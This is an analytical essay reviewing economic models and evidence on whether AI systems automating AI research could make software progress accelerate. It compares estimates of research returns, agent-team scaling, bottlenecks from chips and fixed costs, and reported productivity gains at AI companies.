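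Small experiments can mislead when a method's benefit depends on scale. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who studied a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attributed a factor of about 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on scale and a factor of about 2.6 to the rest. A single small test would have understated much of that gain, although a series of tests at different scales might have revealed the trend.

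Better software also reduces the computing needed for experiments at a given level of capability. If efficiency doubles, a company can train models of today's capability with half the computing, so it can run twice as many such experiments on the same chips. But with those chips it still can't run more experiments that use as much computing as its largest training run. The argument seems to depend mainly on which kind of experiment progress requires. If progress requires experiments at a given level of capability, efficiency gains allow more of them, and computing becomes less of a bottleneck as the loop runs. If it requires full-size experiments, their number stays fixed while the number of researchers grows.

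AI researchers also run on the same chips as their experiments, so a company that doubles its AI workforce by using more chips has fewer left to test the AIs' ideas. Training data might run short too. Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who expect a data bottleneck, but they also cite a contrary argument that most algorithmic progress has helped models learn more from the same data.

### What extra agents add

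Even with enough chips for experiments, a larger AI workforce helps only if its members contribute something new. Jones's model represents this effect with the duplication exponent λ, and studies of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) have begun to show how much a larger team can add.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam argues that models of the self-improvement loop greatly overestimate the value of large teams. He accepts that more agents can finish many kinds of work sooner, but finds that they add little to what he calls intelligence, the ability to solve harder problems. He thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in the number of agents brings the same additional gain. If returns are worse than that, the gain shrinks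 with each tenfold increase.

Naam contrasts this with the models' assumptions. In Eth and Davidson's illustration, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, above the maximum of 1 in Jones's model.

Logarithmic returns would greatly reduce the gains from repeatedly doubling a team. Suppose the first doubling makes research 41% faster, as it would with λ = 0.5. The table compares the case where each later doubling makes research another 41% faster with the logarithmic case, where each adds only the same absolute amount as the first.

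| Number of agents | Pace of research if λ stays at 0.5 | Pace with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 1 billion | about 31,600 | 13 |

With logarithmic returns, λ falls as the team grows. At 100 agents, 1% more agents speed up research by only 0.16%. With β = 0.4, a loop that would accelerate forever if λ stayed at 0.5 would instead slow down with as few as three agents. Naam is therefore right that logarithmic returns can't sustain an explosion if each doubling of efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research than the last.

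It is much less certain that returns to research labour are logarithmic. Naam's comparison with the models covers teams of up to 100 agents, and he then extrapolates to a billion, ten million times as many. He says the experiments are imperfect, he would like more data, and returns may change. Results from small teams also provide little evidence, because the two columns in the table differ by less than 10% at four agents.

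Here too, the shape of the gains depends on the scale. Gains that look logarithmic on ECI would follow a power law on METR's time horizon. Neither scale directly measures how fast agents improve software, which is what λ describes.

Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, where the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per researcher rose 124-fold, but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments grow as a power of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1. But experiments also need chips, so the figures may reflect a shortage of computing power as much as any weakness of large AI teams.

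Other studies of agent teams give mixed results. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports a test of single agents against five kinds of team on two reasoning benchmarks. With the same amount of computing, a single agent almost always did at least as well as a team. The researchers think this is because agents can lose information each time they pass work to one another. Teams did better when the researchers had heavily corrupted the input text, and they gained more when the underlying models were weaker. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* describes a flag-guessing game in which each agent sees only part of the flag. Groups of 16 agents did best, and larger groups split into opposing camps. We can't infer much about long research projects from either result, because the Stanford study used older models on text problems and the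 flag game is a toy problem that requires the agents to agree.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found larger benefits when agents could share discoveries while they worked. The agents had no assigned roles and communicated through a shared folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, a team of k communicating agents did as well as about 4k independent ones, and the advantage grew with k. A constant fourfold advantage would not have improved the returns to further doublings of team size, but because the advantage grew, larger teams lost less to diminishing returns than the same number of independent agents did. Returns may still have been low in absolute terms, since even 33 communicating agents solved only 8% of the tasks.

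Park and colleagues also tried two tasks closer to research, with four agents on each. In one, agents fitted irregular shapes into as little space as possible. The communicating team scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best of four independent agents and 0.894 for the best earlier solution. In the other, agents wrote the smallest program they could to recognise handwritten digits. The team got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best human solution. Agents got a clear score after every attempt in both tasks. Without such a measure of progress, or with little computing power, independent agents may do better.

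These results suggest that teams do better at work like speeding up code, where agents can test each change. The results are weaker evidence about choosing a new research direction, where it may take months to tell good ideas from bad ones.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, used far more agents. According to Naam, about 10,000 of them worked at the same time for 88 hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. Running them in parallel therefore saved time, if one agent could have solved the problem at all. But as Naam points out, the number of agents doesn't show how much each extra one contributed. Measuring that would require runs with, say, 100 and 1,000 agents on the same problem.

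Returns could also improve as companies learn to train agents for teamwork. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools to exchange messages, and encourages them to pursue goals together. Studies of models without this training may therefore underestimate what newer teams can do. According to the article, larger teams will probably achieve more only up to a point, and they may be prone to groupthink.

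The loop depends on how fast coordination between agents improves, which an experiment at a single point in time can't measure. In Trammell's model, if coordination improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell proposes giving teams of different sizes the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for a fixed period, and then repeating the test with better coordination tools. Fixing the period would help separate the effect of duplicated effort from the effect of research getting harder.

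Naam's distinction between speed and intelligence also matters less if AI progress comes mostly from many moderate improvements. The growth equation requires more improvements per month, and a large team of agents that is faster but no more intelligent could supply them. But if progress depends on rare conceptual breakthroughs that no number of present agents would find, faster work on easier problems won't sustain the loop. Naam expects such breakthroughs to be necessary, and says the harder question is whether teams of agents can produce them.

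### Growth spurts

Growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows down, can occur when AI speeds up only some parts of AI development. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, training a model requires two processes, and their computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If AI systems improve only the second process, its cost shrinks toward zero while the cost of the first stays the same, so each further improvement raises overall efficiency less. If the first process accounted for 10% of the cost at the start, overall efficiency can rise at most 10-fold, just as 90% automation with σ = 0 raises research output at most 10-fold.

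Even a small process that AI can't improve can end an acceleration early. The earlier loop with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4 accelerates forever if AI improves everything. The table shows how long it accelerates if part of the cost stays fixed.

| Starting share of cost that AI can't reduce | Rise in efficiency before growth starts to slow | Maximum rise in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none, growth slows from the start | 10-fold |
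| 1% | about 7-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.1% | about 67-fold | 1,000-fold |

In this example, growth starts to slow once the fixed cost makes up about 7% of the total. If that share starts at 1%, the growth rate of overall efficiency rises by only about 11% before it falls, and it returns to its original level by the time efficiency has risen 20-fold. If the loop accelerated more strongly, growth would speed up more and for longer, but the maximum rise in overall efficiency would be the same.

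An acceleration can also end because the process AI is improving has limited room for improvement, as with low-level chip code. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may help more with running models efficiently and getting better results from existing ones than with designing new model architectures, where testing a change is expensive. They suggest recording which kinds of algorithm gain most from AI help. An acceleration that comes from the easy parts stalls unless AI also starts to speed up the part that has become the bottleneck.

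## What do past returns to research show?

The returns to research, r, are easier to estimate than most other properties of the self-improvement loop, because people have been improving AI software for decades. An estimate needs two growth rates:

r = (growth rate of software efficiency) / (growth rate of research input)

Calculating r from doubling times gives the same answer. If efficiency doubles every 9 months and the number of researchers doubles every 12 months, r is 12/9, or about 1.33.

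The ratio equals λ/β only if both growth rates have been steady for some years, because efficiency responds slowly to a change in hiring. Take a field with a true r of 1.25 (λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4), where the number of researchers has long grown by 22% a year. If that number suddenly starts to grow 2.4-fold a year, the measured ratio drops to 0.29 and is still only 0.66 three years later. An observer would conclude that a fully automated loop would slow down, when it would actually speed up. Estimates from recent AI data could be too low for this reason, since staff numbers at the leading companies have grown very quickly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

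The method also assumes that people did nearly all the research, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does for the years it covers. As AI systems take over more of the work, staff counts leave out a growing part of the research input, and the ratio comes out too high.

### The published estimates

In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues published an early estimate of the returns to research in computer chess. Tadepalli lists it with later estimates, including two from 2025 by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

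| Field | Method | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Statistical estimate from past research | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4, adjusted by judgement | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |
| Computer vision | Efficiency growth over research growth | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | Efficiency growth over research growth | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
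| Several fields of computing | Doubling times of efficiency, compared with growth in the number of researchers | none | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Running AI models (inference) | Four pooled measures of efficiency growth over growth in AI company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

The chess figure is the only central estimate below 1, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns programs for a single game. Language models are much closer to what the loop would have to improve. The whole range for language models is above 1, but Ho and Whitfill themselves warn that such estimates rest on weak data.

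These six results are not fully independent, because Forethought's figure starts from Epoch AI's work on computer vision and Tadepalli's pool includes a measurement from the same field. They also don't all describe the same quantity. Forethought counts any software improvement that is as useful as running more copies of the model, including gains in capability. Tadepalli counts only reductions in the computing a model needs for tasks it can already perform.

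Whether r is just above or just below 1 makes little difference at first. With λ = 0.5 and a first doubling of 6 months, the tenth doubling takes 11 months if r is 0.83, the chess value, and about 5 months if r is 1.07. It takes 6 weeks at the language-model value of 1.89. At the ends of Tadepalli's range, it would take less than a month (r = 2.52) or about 23 years (r = 0.45).

### How Forethought arrives at 1.2

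Epoch AI found that the training efficiency of computer vision systems doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Forethought adjusts this number for the differences it expects once AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Epoch AI's estimate | 1.4 |
| Better capabilities | A company can use an efficiency gain to train a more capable model, which is worth more than extra copies of the old one | 2.8 |
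| Post-training | Fine-tuning, tools and better prompts add to progress | 4 |
| No growth in chips for experiments | Researchers can't keep running more experiments | 3 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | Researchers lose the easy discoveries that each new scale has offered | 1.7 |
| Fewer easy discoveries left | Returns fall as software approaches its limits, by about 0.5 by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the starting one only because several large adjustments nearly cancel out. For the capability adjustment, Forethought chose a factor of 2, between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Without this adjustment, the final value would be 0.6, and a fully automated loop would slow down. Without the adjustment for hardware scale, the final value would be 2.1. The hardware adjustment comes from two estimates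 of how fast image classification became more efficient. Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held performance fixed, estimated every 16 months.

Forethought's range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, is a factor of three on either side of 1.2. Forethought spreads probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of the probability above 1. Its estimate of a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates after full automation is therefore a restatement of its judgement about r.

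Forethought also expects r to keep falling as software improves. With its median values, r drops below 1 after about seven doublings of software, so a loop that starts out accelerating would later enter a sub-exponential phase.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli turns his two conditions for acceleration, one for efficiency and one for capability, into ratios of growth rates:

efficiency returns = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research)

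capability returns = (rate at which the human share shrinks) / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research)

Growth keeps accelerating in the long run only if both are above 1. The calibration has six inputs:

| Input | Baseline | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency on fixed tasks | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 to 7.5 | Four studies, pooled |
| Growth of research labour | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9 to 3.2 | Staff at OpenAI and other AI companies since late 2022 |
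| Growth of the 50% time horizon | 6.9-fold a year | 4.8 to 10.6 | METR's measurements since 2023 |
| Share of horizon growth that comes from software | 46% | 31% to 71% | Algorithmic progress compared with growth in training compute |
| How quickly long tasks become rare (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Human completion times on METR's tasks |
| Substitution between research tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Epoch AI's model of automation |

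The ratios use the logarithms of the yearly factors. These logarithms are 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research labour, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI labour about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed for the loop to keep its pace.

The human share of research is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI systems can do. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how automated each one is, but it published only totals. Tadepalli infers the share from time horizons instead. He ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. The automated share is then the share of all working hours spent on tasks shorter than the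 horizon.

He also assumes that, for tasks longer than about four hours, the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). At k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. METR found that the horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. On these figures, software progress alone would reduce the human share by about 69% a year, which is 3.45 times as fast as the capability condition requires.

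The calculation uses only the growth rate of the horizon, and METR found the same doubling time for an 80% chance of success as for a 50% chance. The large gap between a 50% chance of success and reliable automation therefore matters less than it might seem.

The estimate of k is a bigger weakness. Only 15 of METR's 96 tasks with suitable measured times take people longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli fits the curve to all tasks longer than one hour, k falls to 0.52, and a doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work. Capability returns are still 1.37 in that case. They are 1.35 if k keeps its baseline value but σ is 0, and 0.53 if both inputs take their lowest values. METR also chose the tasks itself, and AI researchers' working hours may be spread quite differently between short and long tasks.

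### Why 49% is not a probability

To find out how much the uncertainty in the inputs matters, Tadepalli drew random values for all six from their ranges, 200,000 times.

| | Baseline | Median of the draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

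Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. In 37%, only capability improves fast enough, and in 7%, only efficiency does. In the remaining 7%, neither does. The median for capability is well below the baseline because the ranges for k and σ extend much further down than up.

The 49% is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, so a different choice would give a different share. He says it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. He adds that the data are too noisy to support a precise probability even if the model is right, and that they describe past AI development, which may differ from how companies work now. The model also leaves out chips for experiments, and sampling within the model cannot account for that bottleneck.

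He finds that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws, and he considers this finding more robust. The comparison doesn't depend on the growth rate of research labour, which is in the denominator of both ratios.

To rank the sources of uncertainty, he calculates how much of the variance in the yes-or-no outcome would disappear if researchers knew one input exactly. Knowing efficiency progress would remove 45%, knowing the growth of research labour would remove 11%, and knowing any other single input would remove at most 2%. Knowing all five inputs other than efficiency progress would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs, so eliminating it would require knowing all six.

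Efficiency progress matters so much because its range is wide and its baseline is almost exactly at the threshold. The share of draws that produce an explosion rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Capability returns are usually far enough above 1 that a moderate error in k or σ doesn't change the outcome. Time horizon growth, one of the most closely watched trends in AI, accounts for almost none of the uncertainty.

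The simulation draws each input independently, though two of them are related. The software share of horizon growth depends on the speed of algorithmic progress, which the efficiency input also measures. If researchers have overestimated that speed, both conditions become harder to meet.

### How fast does AI software improve?

Tadepalli's figure for efficiency progress is a weighted average of four measurements, with a weight of one half on the inference measurement and one sixth on each of the other three. Dividing each measurement by his baseline growth in research labour shows how much r depends on the weights.

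| What the study measured | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| The part of training progress that doesn't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

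The inference measurement is the closest to the quantity used in the growth model, because the cost of running an AI model determines how many AI researchers a company can afford to run. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues had to infer it from the prices of a few open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) between April 2024 and November 2025. Their 90% interval is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year.

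Progress looks much faster when measured by price alone. Other work puts the yearly fall in the price of a fixed level of performance at between 9-fold and 900-fold, depending on the test and the score. Part of this comes from cheaper hardware and changes in what companies charge. Part also comes from spending more on training to make a model cheaper to run, for example by training a small model to imitate a large one. By one estimate, a company can cut running costs tenfold this way if it uses 10 to 100 times as much computing for training. A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep making such increases.

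The lowest of the four measurements comes from Gundlach and colleagues' other study, which traced most past training gains to methods whose benefits depend on scale. Suppose a new method halves the computing needed to train a small model but reduces it tenfold for a large one. As companies move from small models to large ones, measured efficiency rises another fivefold without any new discovery. This source of progress would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

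Even so, 1.09-fold a year is probably an underestimate of how fast software would improve in a software intelligence explosion, because researchers who already have a lot of computing power could still invent methods that work well at that scale. The study shows that past growth in chips and past software progress are hard to separate, but not how quickly software would improve if the number of chips stopped growing.

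Tadepalli's pooled range, 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, barely reflects this disagreement because it practically excludes one of his four measurements. Dropping that measurement would raise efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26. By a rough calculation, if each draw instead used one of the four measurements at random, with the same weights, about 57% of draws would still have efficiency returns above 1, but about a sixth would have returns close to 0.1.

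Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 over seven years. That is about 2.5-fold a year, the same as Tadepalli's baseline. But GPT-2 is an old and weak model, and progress toward its level may not match progress at the frontier. AI companies also keep many of their best methods secret, and Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside these companies among the biggest unknowns that new data could resolve.

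### What counts as research input?

The value of r is just as sensitive to the number of researchers as to efficiency, though the number of researchers looks easier to measure. The table uses Tadepalli's efficiency growth throughout and varies only the measure of research input.

| Measure of research input | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 1.23-fold | 4.4 |
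| Low end of Tadepalli's range | 1.9-fold | 1.44 |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2.4-fold | 1.07 |
| Staff and chips for experiments | 3.2-fold | 0.80 |

A company's total headcount includes sales, legal and administrative staff. If their number grows faster than the number of researchers, the estimate of r will be too low. Headcount also gives a new graduate the same weight as an experienced researcher, though the mix has probably changed as companies grew.

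It is also unclear whose research produced the gains. OpenAI's staff grew quickly from a small base, but the company also used methods published by other laboratories and universities. If AI progress comes from the whole field, the field's slower growth is the right comparison, and r is much higher. If a few leading companies now make most of the important discoveries, their staff growth is the better measure.

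Including chips for experiments lowers loop strength further than the table's 0.80 suggests. The calculation behind that figure gives chips about two-thirds of the weight in research input and people one-third. If AI systems replace the people while the number of chips stays fixed, 1% better software raises research input by only about a third of 1%. Loop strength is then 0.80 × 1/3, or about 0.27, far below the threshold. This estimate is probably too low, because better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, but the result depends heavily on whether past progress came from people or from chips.

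Forethought reduces r by only a quarter to account for the end of growth in chips for experiments. Its equation gives research labour and experiments equal weight, which would imply cutting r by half if both had been growing at the same rate. Forethought justifies the smaller cut by arguing that the most useful experiments are about as large as the training run of a leading model. Leading models grew as chips became more plentiful, so researchers could not run more of these experiments than before. On this view, past progress didn't depend on a growing number of large experiments, so a fixed number would slow progress less than the equation implies.

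A similar dispute concerns recent progress at Anthropic. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, describes METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. One objection was that the company's spending on computing had grown even faster. If so, the faster progress doesn't by itself show that returns to research are high.

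### From human researchers to AI researchers

Even an accurate r for human research might not apply to AI researchers. A company whose staff grows 2.4-fold a year is about 13 times as large after three years, whereas Forethought's simulation starts with a 900-fold increase in research labour, because it replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. If large teams duplicate more of each other's work than small ones, r would be lower than the human record suggests.

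Making researchers think faster speeds up progress more than adding researchers does, because it doesn't lead to duplicated work. Forethought estimates that 30 times as many researchers would make progress 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think 30 times as fast would make it 5.5 times as fast. With its median values, r is 1.2 if better software supplies more researchers and 2 if it supplies only faster ones. How companies would divide an efficiency gain between speed and numbers is unknown, and chips may limit how fast a model can run.

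The record also covers a period when AI research still had easy gains available. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data used to train it. Researchers can make each of these discoveries only once. An estimate from 2012–2023 applies to the future only if researchers keep making discoveries of similar value with similar effort.

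### Are ideas in AI getting harder to find?

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that points toward lower returns. They found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit has become more expensive. They conclude from an economic model of recursive self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

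Smith describes the debate as a race between the growing difficulty of research and AI's growing ability to do it. In Jones's model, ideas get harder to find at both r = 0.83 and r = 1.89, so the loop doesn't necessarily slow down as ideas get harder to find.

Computer chips show how different these two claims are. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom and others, found that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Ideas had become harder to find. But an 18-fold increase is only about 4 doublings of research input, and chip density doubled about 22 times over the same period, so r was around 5. Progress in chips didn't explode, because denser chips didn't automatically supply more chip researchers.

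The broader claim that ideas are getting harder to find is also disputed. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study of research spending, patents and growth at American firms over more than four decades. The study found that firms now get, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research, and that their ability to turn ideas into growth has been fairly stable. This is only indirect evidence about AI, because a firm's growth is quite different from the efficiency of its software.

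The rising cost of AI progress is more directly relevant, but it includes spending on chips as well as researchers. Spending on computing has grown about 3.7-fold a year, according to figures Tadepalli cites. His baseline for efficiency growth would give an r of 0.70 if measured against computing spending alone, compared with 1.07 for staff. The rising cost could therefore mean that discoveries are getting harder, or that companies are using far more chips per researcher and gaining less from each additional chip. AI researchers would make up for a shortage of human labour, but they wouldn't by themselves supply more chips.

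## How strong is the loop inside AI companies now?

Past returns to research mostly reflect years when people did nearly all the work. To judge the loop today, we also need to know how much more research a company gets done when its AI systems improve. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large this gain would have to be for progress to accelerate by itself, then compared that threshold with what AI companies have reported.

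### The 15% threshold

Loop strength is made up of three terms. Cunningham and colleagues have estimates for two of them, the returns to research and the response of capability to software efficiency, so they solve for the third, the response of research effort to capability.

The estimate of the returns to research assumes that software efficiency triples each year. Research staff and chips for experiments have also each grown about threefold a year, so the estimated returns are 1.

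The estimate of how capability responds to better software comes from comparing the ECI scores of many models with the compute used to train them. Scores rise by about 6.5 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. If better software has the same effect as more training compute, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The response of research effort must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. With returns of 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last if it is to come as quickly. A doubling adds 4.5 points, and 4.5 gains of about 15% roughly double research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic, which makes both models, would meet the condition if switching to the newer one made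 its research 15% more productive.

### The 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues start their comparison in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the system card (technical report) of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. To reach the threshold, research productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

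The table shows how the result changes with the inputs. The first row is the published calculation, and the others use different estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Inputs | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| Fourfold productivity, software efficiency triples each year | 0.56 |
| Software efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 1.18 |
| Software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Productivity only doubles | 0.28 |
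| Fourfold productivity, but people are a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Productivity doubles, and people are a third of research effort | 0.09 |

The 10-fold figure is Anson Ho's 2026 estimate and covers every stage of building a model, while the threefold figure covers only pretraining. If Ho is right and research effort has only tripled each year, the loop is already above the threshold. So the conclusion that the loop is below the threshold depends on one of the least certain numbers in the calculation.

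Most of the other corrections lower the result. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They also point out that research needs chips as well as people, so making people more productive raises total research effort by a smaller factor. One estimate they cite puts researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of developing a model. If people contribute a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total only 1.6-fold.

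The returns to research may also be below 1 by now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they think running these models is probably still a small share of total spending. Including it would raise the estimated growth in research effort and so lower the estimated returns.

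The 9% is also an average over 16 points, while the threshold applies to the next point. Suppose the first 8 points made no difference to research and the last 8 made it four times as productive. Each of the last 8 points would then have raised productivity by about 19%, enough for an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their comparison is also slightly mismatched, because the survey was about Mythos Preview and the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8.

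### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Naam is more pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, let alone run away. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, his estimate puts the present strength at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, each ECI point would then add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have multiplied it by 1.3 to 1.6.

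The two estimates are compatible with the same returns to research. The last two rows of the table change only the assumptions about research effort, and they give loop strengths of 0.09 and 0.19, close to Naam's range.

Cunningham and colleagues' indirect method, which uses the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, can also give a value this low. They infer from older studies that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. If the spending share is 10%, each point adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and loop strength is again between 0.1 and 0.2. Reaching the threshold would take a share of at least one half. If a point is worth only 15% more copies, even a company that spent its whole research budget on running AI researchers would fall slightly short.

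This method relies on measurements from 2023 that may not apply to current agents, and the 10% share is only an illustration. It also misses some of what a better model adds, because the older model can't do some tasks however many copies a company runs.

Part of Naam's case rests on OpenAI's record of how often its models finish research tasks without human help. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded 86% of the time. Naam puts the task length for an 80% success rate at about 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to the average for the first seven months of 2026. By comparison, he infers a horizon of around 4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks, 16 times as long. (He gets this from its ECI score, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that 5 points double the horizon.)

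Naam concludes that real AI research is at least an order of magnitude harder for models than benchmarks suggest, although he says the comparison is not like for like. But the loop depends on how quickly the models' contribution grows, so whether the gap is closing matters more than its size at any one time. The flat results from January to July are better evidence for his view. Even so, the models could have improved without better results if researchers gave them harder tasks as they improved, since two tasks that take a person 15 minutes can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system. And a model that needs help with most long tasks can still save its users a lot of time.

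Others read the same period differently. Naam reports that the *AI 2040* team thinks reality is following its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, more closely than even the team expected. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about an explosion. He notes that the argument for one rests on many assumptions, but thinks AI will soon be strongly superhuman in most respects even without an explosion.

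Anthropic's code output challenges a low estimate more directly. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. For example, if writing code is one third of a researcher's work and its contribution follows a simple power law, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of 8, or 2. If coding is half of the work, the multiplier is 2.8.

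Kwa assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even a twofold gain for researchers doesn't contradict Naam, because people supply only part of research effort. A twofold gain gives a loop strength of 0.28 if people supply all of the effort and 0.09 if they supply a third.

### What staff and company figures can show

Staff surveys report much larger gains than controlled trials do. METR asked 349 technical workers how AI tools had changed the value of their work in early 2026, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, though METR gives reasons to doubt these numbers.

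In a trial with software developers that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated a speed-up from AI of only 4% among newly recruited participants, too small to distinguish from zero. METR still thinks AI probably made developers faster by then. The trial measured only the developers and tasks that stayed in it, and the speed-up could be much higher among those that didn't. This problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful, because the developers who gain most from it are the least willing to work without it.

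Anthropic's surveys have had similar problems. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February risk report that dealt with automated research. It found that the staff survey gave little evidence about risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR also criticised the report for overlooking a substantial acceleration before full automation.

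Anthropic has since published an index of how much of its AI research is automated. The company reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A person still supervises the work that Claude leads. Naam notes that the chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks, but completing none autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, an obvious source of bias.

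The index measures how widely AI participates in research, so the rise from under 1% to 26% doesn't measure how much faster research as a whole has become. A task that AI leads may take nearly as long as before if people have to wait for an experiment or check the result, and the tasks AI doesn't lead may take up most of the time.

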